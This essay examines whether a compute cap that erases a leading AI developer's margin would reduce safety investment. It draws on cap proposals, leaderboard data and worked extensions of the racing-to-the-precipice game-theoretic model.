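# Whether a Compute Cap That Erases the Leader's Margin Reduces Safety Investment

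## What a compute cap, a leader's margin and safety investment are

A compute cap is a limit, set by law or agreement, on the computing power a developer may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. People who propose caps mostly want to slow the arrival of AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so that researchers have more time to develop methods for controlling them.

Suppose two frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, are competing, and one is ahead because it owns more chips. A cap then limits how much computing power each can use to train a model. The leader's next model would have needed more than the cap allows, so the leader stops at the limit. The other company had planned a smaller model that fits under the cap, so it continues as before and eventually catches up.

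In some economic and game-theoretic models of technology races, evenly matched rivals take fewer precautions than a leader with a comfortable margin. If the same is true of AI, a compute cap that erases the leader's margin could lead developers to spend less on safety, even though the cap is a safety rule. The two questions are whether this would happen and whether the world would be in more danger if it did.

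### Compute and the ways to cap it

"Compute" means computing power. As *Transformative AI and Compute* explains, the amount of compute a job used is the number of basic operations the machines carried out. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) Training compute is the total for a whole model. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre includes data preparation, training, fine-tuning and any other computation that fed into the network.

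Regulators like this quantity for practical reasons. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), they can estimate it before training starts and verify it afterwards, and a high threshold exempts small companies and academics because only very expensive runs reach it. The paper also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) note that large stocks of AI chips are hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and very few firms make them.

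A compute cap can apply to each training run or to all the compute a company uses for development. Under a per-run cap, a company with twice its rival's chips cannot train a bigger model than the limit allows, but it can still run twice as many experiments and learn from them. Under a cap on the total, the extra chips no longer help with development.

Some recent proposals instead limit the *share* of its compute that a developer can use to make models more capable. If one company has three times as many chips as another and both are limited to 15%, the larger company can still use three times as much compute for this research. Both companies slow down, but the ratio between them stays the same, so this kind of cap doesn't bring rivals level. The worry applies most directly to a cap set at a fixed number of FLOP, and only if the cap is *binding*, meaning low enough that at least one developer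 would exceed it if allowed.

### What people have proposed

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains an early draft of such a treaty. The treaty would ban developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold and start negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban.

The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. This limit is less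 severe than it sounds, because 16 chips running continuously at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years.

This cap would bind many developers besides the leader. By the draft's figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and neither led the field. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up the American lead. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of a possible agreement.

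Aguirre's cap, which also remains a proposal, would start a thousand times higher. Governments would impose a hard limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, adjustable later, and a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the speed at which a model runs. No developer had trained a model that large when he wrote, so the cap would have constrained nobody at first. It would have started to constrain the best-equipped developer when that developer reached the limit while the others were still below it, which is almost exactly the two-company case above.

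The share limits come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggested that the US government require frontier companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead cap capabilities research directly, at 15% of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year the point at which AI systems improve one another in a rapid feedback loop, and they call a year most likely insufficient.

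Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes a supply-side approach called a "hardwired pause", in which states would halt production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run approved models.

Leading AI companies are asking for measures other than a compute cap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. They include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor, but none limits compute.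 OpenAI's proposal of the same day would set its first threshold by whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### The leader's margin

There are two ways to measure a leader's lead. The *capability margin* is how much more capable its best system is than the second developer's. The *time margin* is how many months the second developer needs to reach the leader's present capability. Scher and colleagues use the time margin when they guess that, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

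The capability margin and the time margin need not move together. A ten-point gap on a test might represent a three-month lead in a year of fast progress and a nine-month lead in a slow one. A cap that slows the whole field could therefore shrink the capability margin while leaving the time margin about the same. Race models tend to include a "gap" without specifying which margin it represents.

### Safety investment and disaster risk

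Safety investment is the money, compute and staff that a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance that its system causes harm. Three workable measures are the share of resources that goes to safety work, the time spent testing, and the developer's willingness to stop. The last two are close to how *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines responsible development, which includes testing during development, delaying a release until the evidence is good enough, and abandoning projects that fail a high bar.

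Anthropic's steps in late 2026 illustrate all three. Mynavi News reports that the company moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow. It is trying out a rule that, for 14 days after training ends, a model that advances the frontier may not help with research to make the next generation more capable. It also postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January 2027, with a further delay if its safeguards still look inadequate by then. These figures come from the company, and without its total staff count, the number of people transferred is a weak measure of the share of its effort that goes to safety.

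The measures can also give conflicting results, so anyone who claims that safety investment rose or fell has to specify which measure they are using. In an illustrative breakdown by Larsen and Dean, a company puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research, 4% into other research, including safety, and 4% into automatic checks for misuse. If a cap forced that company to switch off half its capabilities research, safety work would become a larger share of all research even though the company had run no extra safety experiments.

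Disaster risk, the probability of a catastrophe, is separate from safety investment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) ties the chance of losing control of a model to how carefully its developer trains it, how well people can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. These are all safety investment in a broad sense. But risk also depends on what the system could do if it went wrong, which a cap affects directly.

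A toy calculation shows why the two come apart. Let *h* be the chance that a system causes a catastrophe if its developer takes no precautions, and let *s* be the fraction of that hazard which the precautions remove, on the assumption that more safety investment removes more. Then

disaster risk = *h* × (1 − *s*).

For example, without a cap the leader might build a very capable system with *h* = 40% and, having a comfortable margin, take enough care that *s* = 0.5. The risk of disaster, *h*(1 − *s*), is then 20%. With a cap, the system is weaker, so *h* = 20%, but the rivals are level and in a hurry, so *s* drops to 0.3. Precaution falls by two fifths, but the risk still falls to 14%.

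The numbers are invented, and slightly different ones reverse the result. If the cap had brought *h* down only to 30%, the risk would have risen to 21%. The cap lowers disaster risk if it cuts the hazard to less than about 71% of its old value, and raises the risk if the hazard stays above that. This threshold is the ratio of the (1 − *s*) terms before and after the cap, 0.5/0.7.

The favourable case weakens over time because algorithms improve. The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, according to the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, after two years a run at an unchanged cap can do what a run nine times larger did at the start. The hazard rises again, while the rivals may still be level and still in a hurry. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms as well as compute, though it describes this step as controversial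 and normally a bad idea.

### The race to the bottom

The idea that competition reduces precaution predates all these proposals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an influential verbal account of it in 2019, building on a formal race model from 2016.

They argue that safety work takes time and money that a company could have spent on going faster. When several companies are competing for the same prize and coming first brings the largest reward, speed is worth more to each of them than it would be to a company working alone. If one company cuts its safety work to gain speed, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others cut theirs too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems, and each would have preferred that nobody had cut. This is a collective action problem because each company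 does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

Askell and colleagues assume that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage. They concede that there may be no such advantage in AI, and describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also ask why drug companies, which gain by being early too, do not race to the bottom in the same way. They answer that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the seller.

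All of this compares racing with not racing. The paper discusses the effect of a race's closeness only briefly, mostly in footnotes. According to one, how much racing reduces responsible development depends partly on how close the race is. According to another, in a race with no finishing line, a larger gap gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. This is the basis of the worry about compute caps, but the paper has no model or data of its own to support it.

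Seven years later, companies speak openly of the pressure. A News reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and that it has since cited the competitive cost of the pause as a reason for common standards. A company that wants its rivals bound by the same rule has a commercial motive to cite that cost, but OpenAI did pause the work.

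### Three claims in one

The worry that a compute cap would backfire joins three claims:

1. *The levelling claim*: the cap closes the gap between the leader and the trailing developer.
2. *The incentive claim*: a smaller gap lowers safety investment.
3. *The no-offset claim*: nothing else that the cap does makes up for the loss.

The worry is justified only if all three claims are true, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Someone who gives each claim a 70% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all three are true at about 34%.

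The levelling claim, that a cap erases the leader's margin, fails if the cap is too high to constrain anyone, if it limits developers proportionally and so preserves the ratios between them, or if the leader is ahead because of better algorithms and data, which a limit on chips does not take away. The incentive claim, that losing the margin reduces safety investment, fails if coming first is worth little, if liability makes cutting corners expensive, or if leaders with a wide margin don't use it to invest more in safety, since there is then less safety investment to lose.

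The no-offset claim is the hardest to defend, because a single large enough offset would refute it. Weaker systems could be such an offset, as in the calculation above. A legal minimum for safety research could be another. If the law reserves a quarter of compute for published safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests, competition cannot push that share below a quarter, although it can still shorten testing and make a company slower to stop. A cap that binds every developer may also make it easier for them to hold back together.

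## How much of a leader's margin a compute cap removes

The levelling claim depends on how much of a lead comes from compute and how much from algorithms, data and staff.

### The parts of a lead

A cap counted in FLOP limits training compute directly, so neither extra chips nor cheaper ones allow a larger run once a developer reaches the limit. Google, Meta and Amazon design some of their own hardware, and Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, think that teams inside such companies probably get it earlier and at lower cost than outsiders do. At the limit, this saves those teams money but doesn't increase the compute they can use for a run.

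Algorithmic efficiency is how good a model a developer can make with a given number of operations. A compute cap does not reduce a lead in algorithmic efficiency, and how long that lead lasts depends mostly on secrecy. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of its GPT-2 model in 2019 but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues conclude that improvements now reach rivals mainly through leaks, independent discovery or employees changing companies.

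The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* takes nearly the opposite view of the race between countries. It argues that each side soon copies or steals what the other discovers, so America's lead in models comes from having about ten times China's compute. If that is right, a cap that both countries reached would remove nearly all of America's lead.

It is harder to say how much of an advantage in data a cap would remove. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer holding most of the high-quality data could gain a considerable advantage, and a cap would probably make that advantage matter more, since a rival could no longer make up for poor data with a larger training run. But developers also produce training data by running models, which takes compute. Aguirre's proposal counts data preparation towards the limit, so it would cover some of that compute.

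Even the part of a leader's margin that comes from staff increasingly depends on chips. Larsen and Dean list automated labour beside human labour among the inputs to AI development. A leader that trained a better model before the cap can still use it to improve algorithms. A cap on new training runs would not remove that advantage, even though it came from compute. A per-run cap would also preserve the leader's advantage in experiments, because it does not restrict them.

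### A worked example in months

Suppose the leader has 4 times the trailing developer's compute and 1.5 times its algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying the two gives the leader a 6-fold lead in *effective compute*, the amount of compute the trailing developer would need to match the leader's model with its own methods.

Suppose also that each developer's compute grows 5-fold a year and its efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. All of these numbers are illustrative. The time margin is the time the trailing developer needs to grow by a factor of 6:

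ln 6 / ln 15 = 0.66 years, or about 8 months.

Now put both developers at the cap. The compute ratio is 1, the leader's only advantage is its 1.5-fold efficiency, and efficiency is the only thing still growing. The time margin becomes

ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months.

The cap removes about 44% of the leader's time margin. If capability rises by an equal step each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, which is a common simplification, the cap removes 77% of the capability margin, shrinking it from ln 6 to ln 1.5. The time margin falls by less because progress is slower under the cap. The trailing developer has a much smaller gap to close, but its effective compute grows 3-fold a year instead of 15-fold.

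The leader's uncapped margin of 8 months is a weighted average of its lead on compute alone, which is ln 4 / ln 5 years (about 10.3 months), and its lead on efficiency alone, which is 4.4 months. The faster-growing input gets more weight. A cap removes the compute lead and leaves the efficiency lead.

A cap can therefore lengthen the time margin. If the leader's two advantages are swapped, so that it has 1.5 times the trailing developer's compute and 4 times its efficiency, it is still 8 months ahead without a cap. With both developers at the cap, the leader's capability margin shrinks from a factor of 6 to a factor of 4, but the trailing developer now needs ln 4 / ln 3 years, or about 15 months, to catch up. Anyone who says that a cap erases the leader's margin is assuming that the lead comes mostly from compute.

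The proportions hardly change if the growth rates are somewhat lower. The 3-fold figure for efficiency matches the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, but the 5-fold figure for compute is an assumption. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010 (4-fold a year), and that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months (about 2.5-fold a year). With those rates, the time margin falls from 9.3 months to 5.3.

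Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. At the example's rates, the same advantage would be a lead of about ten months, so those rates may be somewhat fast.

The result is more sensitive to what happens to efficiency after the cap takes effect. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments take compute. If a strict cap slowed efficiency growth to 2-fold a year and the leader stayed 1.5 times as efficient, the time margin would be 7 months, close to where it started. Below about 1.85-fold a year it would be longer than without the cap. (This assumes that the efficiency *ratio* stays fixed. If rivals instead learn every trick after a fixed delay of, say, four months, the time margin stays at four months however slowly the field moves.)

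### Where the cap is set

The 4.4 months describe the position after both developers have reached the limit. How they get there depends on the level of the cap.

A cap at the leader's present level stops the leader's training compute from growing, while the trailing developer's keeps growing 5-fold a year and closes the 4-fold gap in 10.3 months. Over that period the leader still improves through efficiency, but its advantage in effective compute falls from 6-fold to 1.5-fold.

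A cap at the trailing developer's level immediately closes the compute gap in new training runs. But the leader already has a model that it trained above the limit. If the law lets the leader keep using that model, developers can match it only by using compute more efficiently. The leader needs about 15 months to build a better model under the cap, and the trailing developer needs almost 20 months to match the old one.

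| | Cap at the leader's present level | Cap at the trailing developer's level |
|---|---|---|
| Compute gap in new training runs closes | after 10.3 months | at once |
| Trailing developer matches the leader's present best model | after 7.9 months | after 19.6 months |
| Time margin in the long run | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

So the stricter cap protects the leader's existing model for more than twice as long as the looser one, even though it seems to do more to close the gap between the leader and its rivals. A rule that also required the leader to withdraw that model would remove the protection. How fast a cap closes the gap therefore depends largely on how it treats existing models.

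Both columns assume that the trailing developer can get enough chips to reach the cap, which the cap itself doesn't ensure. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, about 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the United States allowed the chip exports then under discussion. If China's chip supply were at the low end of these projections, a Chinese company might stay below a high cap for years, and the American lead in compute would shrink only as fast as the company's chip supply grew.

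### Why cheaper training has not levelled the field already

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues use this example to show how fast training gets cheaper, but they argue that such a fall need not eliminate the advantage of rich developers.

Its model has two steps. A developer invests *i* dollars, hardware turns the dollars into operations, and algorithms turn the operations into performance *p*:

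*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Here *f*ₕ describes how many operations a dollar buys, and *f*ₐ describes how much performance those operations yield. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget, including the largest, buys more performance each year. The same developers therefore stay ahead as capabilities spread, because the biggest investor has moved on to the next capability by the time a second company can afford the last one.

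The simple version assumes that everyone's spending is constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. These assumptions mostly understate the leaders' advantage. Investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, chiefly among the companies already spending the most, and those companies also kept more of their discoveries to themselves. But in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the same work, Heim and Pilz call it far from clear how competition between developers will evolve.

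A compute cap breaks the symmetry between the two effects. Write *B* for the limit. The model then becomes

*p* = *f*ₐ(min(*f*ₕ(*i*), *B*)).

Once a developer reaches *B*, only better algorithms can raise its performance. Below *B*, cheaper hardware and larger budgets still help too. The access effect therefore continues at full strength up to the cap, while the leader loses both the option of outspending everyone and the part of the performance effect that came from hardware. Losing the option to outspend may be the larger loss, because the lead would otherwise have widened. Comparing the margin under a cap with today's margin leaves out that widening.

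Pilz and colleagues also discuss *performance ceilings*, where a better model is impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has little room to improve and everyone else catches up. A compute cap doesn't impose such a ceiling, because the leader's performance keeps rising as its algorithms improve.

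A limit on capability itself would erase the leader's margin. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say where the first limit should be set.

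In the worked example, a limit at the leader's present capability would let the trailing developer catch up after 8 months, eliminating the capability margin. The leader's better algorithms would make its models cheaper to train but no more capable. Pachocki's proposal would therefore do more to equalize rivals than a compute cap, although it comes from a leading company.

However, Pilz and colleagues point out that an early leader can build its models into products people already use, and so keep its customers after rivals have matched its capabilities.

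### How large the leads are

The best public measurements come from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. After that, 17 models held the top place in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

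The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports this as 17 changes of leader. That is a little misleading, because Epoch counts models, and companies often overtake their own. OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini, and together they led for 194 days. Epoch also counts a change of leader however small the increase in score. GPT-5's 61-day lead ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores half a point higher. Companies therefore hold the lead for longer than seven weeks, although no model since GPT-4 has led for even a third as long as GPT-4 did.

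For a race between companies, the gap between their best models is more informative. In an Epoch AI analysis running to late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 points, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The best score had risen by about 13 points a year since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. At that pace, OpenAI's lead over Google was equal to about two and a half months of progress. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely, so their order is not certain.

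Conversions like this one go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, so the same gap in points now represents roughly half as many months as before.

The next group, *open-weight* models, is further behind. Anyone can download these models' trained parameters, and many of the best come from China. Epoch estimates that the best of them were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, up from three months in the period to October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, which would be about seven months at 13 points a year. Epoch's estimate is lower mostly because it counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer *significantly* better. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

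Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public tests, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems. A company whose released models match its rivals' may be some months ahead with models it hasn't released.

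Another reason to distrust lags of this kind as forecasts is that the trailing developer's progress depends partly on the leader's. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms discovered in America, and a halt would cut off the supply. A cap on the leader would have a similar but milder effect. The worked example lets the trailing developer grow at an unchanged rate, so it probably makes catching up look too fast.

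Epoch's estimates of training compute are also evidence against the idea that the leader is ahead because of its chips. Epoch estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, released a month later. By these estimates, GPT-5 used less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute, yet it scored two and a half points higher. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP that summer would have blocked Grok 4 but allowed GPT-5, the leading model. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for GPT-5 to have used more compute than Grok 4.

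Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of its compute. General progress in algorithms, at 3-fold a year, would account for less than a factor of 2 of that 11-fold difference. Copying, tuning for benchmarks and errors in the estimates presumably account for the rest.

There was little margin to erase among the top companies in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's lead of two and a half months had the same make-up as the lead in the example, a cap would have cut it by about one month, which is less than the time a typical model spends at the top. A cap at the leaders' level would have a larger effect on the number of companies close behind the leaders than on the gap between first and second place, because developers that are four to seven months behind and short of chips could keep adding compute after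 the leaders had reached the limit.

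## What the racing-to-the-precipice model predicts when a cap narrows the gap

The best-known formal support for the incentive claim, that a smaller gap lowers safety investment, is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models a race to build the first powerful AI and calculates how much care each developer takes when all of them want to win. Askell and colleagues built on this model, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. The 2016 journal version is more guarded, saying that the results point to ways of making AI development safer if they hold in more realistic models.

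### The rules of the race

Each developer starts with a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

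Building a successful AI is worth 1 to a developer and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the developer gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a developer considers a rival's win 40% as bad as a disaster. A developer with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

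The size of µ matters because taking every precaution always lowers a developer's score by 1 point. If µ is 10, that is only a tenth of the range of capability, and skill mostly decides who wins. If µ is 0.5, a developer with no skill and no precautions beats a developer with the highest possible skill that takes every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices where no developer can gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real developers could reach this equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts.

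### Why the leader's safety depends on the gap

Suppose that there are two developers and everyone knows both capabilities. Call the gap between them Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing developer can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth just under *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

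*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*.

For example, suppose the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.6 and the enmity is 0.8. The gap is 0.4, so the leader's safety is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. To win, the trailing developer would have to cut its safety to just under 0.1. Winning that way would be worth about 0.1 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), so it gains nothing by undercutting. In the equilibrium it chooses a safety level of 0.1, both scores are 0.5, and the leader wins the tie. The leader can't add more safety without falling behind.

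The game has other equilibria. If the trailing developer took no precautions, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.4. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a good reason to pick Δ/*e*. It studies a more general race in which luck also plays a part, and shows that the leader's choice approaches Δ/*e* as the luck disappears.

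### Adding a cap

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a cap, so the calculations below extend their model. A cap at *k* reduces any capability above *k* to *k*. This is stricter than a real compute cap, which would leave differences in algorithms.

| Cap | Gap | Leader's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 or lower | 0 | 0 | 100% |

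A cap at 0.6 makes disaster certain because it leaves the developers tied. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.5, so that each wins half the time. A win is worth 0.5 and a loss 0.1, so each developer expects 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. If one cuts its safety level to 0.49, it wins every time and gets 0.49. The other then cuts to 0.48, and so on down to zero. At zero, neither can prevent disaster alone, because a developer that raised its safety level would lose to a rival that causes the disaster.

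A compute cap that only narrowed the gap would have a smaller effect. In the earlier example of a leader with four times its rival's compute, the cap removed 77% of the capability margin. Removing the same share of the gap here leaves about 0.09 and raises the risk to 89%.

These increases depend on high enmity. An enmity of 0.8 means that each developer thinks a rival's success is nearly as bad as a catastrophe, which would be a strange opinion if the catastrophe killed everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assigns uncontrolled superintelligence its own harm, which can exceed the value of a safe win, and that amounts to lower enmity. If the enmity is only 0.1, the leader takes complete precautions whenever it is at least 0.1 ahead, so a cap at 0.7 or higher does no harm. But a cap at 0.6 still makes disaster certain, as it does for any enmity above zero. It is hard to believe that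 two developers who barely mind losing to each other would both abandon every precaution, but they do in the model because even the smallest advantage guarantees victory.

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over all the capabilities that the developers might have. With two developers, µ = 0.9 and *e* = 1, the average gap is µ/3 = 0.3. The leader's safety equals the gap when enmity is 1, so the average risk is 70%. A cap at *k* reduces the average gap to

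*k*²/µ − 2*k*³/(3µ²).

At *k* = 0.45, half the maximum, the average gap is 0.15 and the risk is 85%. The increase differs by case:

| Capabilities before the cap | Share of cases | Risk without cap | Risk with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.45 | 25% | 85% | 85% |
| One above, one below | 50% | 55% | 77.5% |
| Both above 0.45 | 25% | 85% | 100% |

Three quarters of the increase comes from cases where the cap constrains only the leader, the situation critics of a cap have in mind.

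Risk increases with the number of developers. With five developers and no cap, the average gap between the top two is µ/6, so the risk is already 85%. The same cap raises it to about 98%, because four times out of five at least two developers are tied at the limit. In this model, a cap that brings many developers level with the leader would therefore be more dangerous than one that brings only the second developer level.

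### When luck also decides the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues remove the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, which is about two states competing for a powerful military technology, the chance that the leader wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *d* is the leader's score minus its rival's. The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

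Luck changes what happens in a tie. When two developers are level, a small cut of size ε raises the chance of winning by *m*ε/4. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the gain is *mesε*/4. The cost is ε/2, because the developer would have won half the time anyway and its system is now more dangerous. The gain and the cost are equal at

*s* = 2/(*me*),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. Tied developers therefore stop cutting well before zero unless the race is very decisive.

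Solving the equilibrium conditions for the developers in the example, with an enmity of 0.8, gives these risks:

| Decisiveness | No cap | Cap at 0.8 | Cap at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| *m* = 10 | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| *m* = 5 | 39% | 47% | 50% |
| *m* = 2.5 | 6% | 4% | 0% |

At *m* = 10 and *m* = 5, a cap still makes disaster more likely, but by 19 and 11 percentage points instead of 50. At *m* = 2.5, a cap makes the race safer. The trailing developer cuts some corners while it is behind, and luck lets it win more than a third of the time. When the two are level, neither thinks cutting corners is worth it. So even in this family of models, a narrower gap doesn't always reduce safety.

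A cap might also change *m*. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and less so when finding it requires searching a wide space of ideas. A compute cap rules out training a larger version of a known model, which looks more like iteration. Developers could still look for better algorithms, which looks more like a search. If the cap lowered *m* from 10 to 5 while bringing the developers level, the risk would fall from 56% to 50%. This is speculative, since Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is difficult to quantify. But anyone using the model to argue against a cap needs a view about the role of luck as well as the size of the gap.

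### What developers know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find, in their 2013 report, that information can be dangerous. They compare a full-information case, in which every developer knows everyone's capability, with two cases in which developers know less.

In the no-information case, developers don't even know their own capability. This is less odd than it sounds, because a company can know what staff and equipment it has without knowing how hard powerful AI is to build or which approach will get there. Suppose that *n* developers all choose safety *s* and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. On the other hand, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the AI is now riskier by ε. The gain *es*ε/µ equals the cost ε/*n* when

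*s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two developers, µ = 0.9 and *e* = 1, safety is 0.45 and the risk is 55%, compared with 70% under full information. Developers are more careful because neither knows that it is in a close race.

In the private-information case, each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Its safety is then

*s*(*c*) = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1.

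More capable developers take more care, because they will probably win anyway. With the earlier numbers, the average risk is 70%, the same as under full information.

With less enmity, full information can be safer than private information. If µ and *e* are both 0.5, the average risk for two developers is 67% when both know each other's capability and 78% when each knows only its own. Public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous when the developers are tied, but when the gap is wide, it lets the leader take precautions without losing the race.

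A cap makes developers more likely to learn that they are tied, because the limit is public, a company that would otherwise exceed it will probably train right up to it, and an inspector has to measure compute to enforce it. Suppose two developers both have a capability of 0.6, with an enmity of 0.8. If each knew only its own capability and believed that its rival's could be anywhere in the range, both would choose a safety level of 0.6/1.8, or one third, and the risk would be 67%. The risk rises to 100% once they know that they are tied.

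Today a company can suspect that its rival is privately using a much larger system. Under a cap that everyone obeys, it knows that no new system, released or not, was trained with more compute than the limit. It still doesn't know how good its rival's algorithms are, so the cap moves developers only part of the way towards the full-information case.

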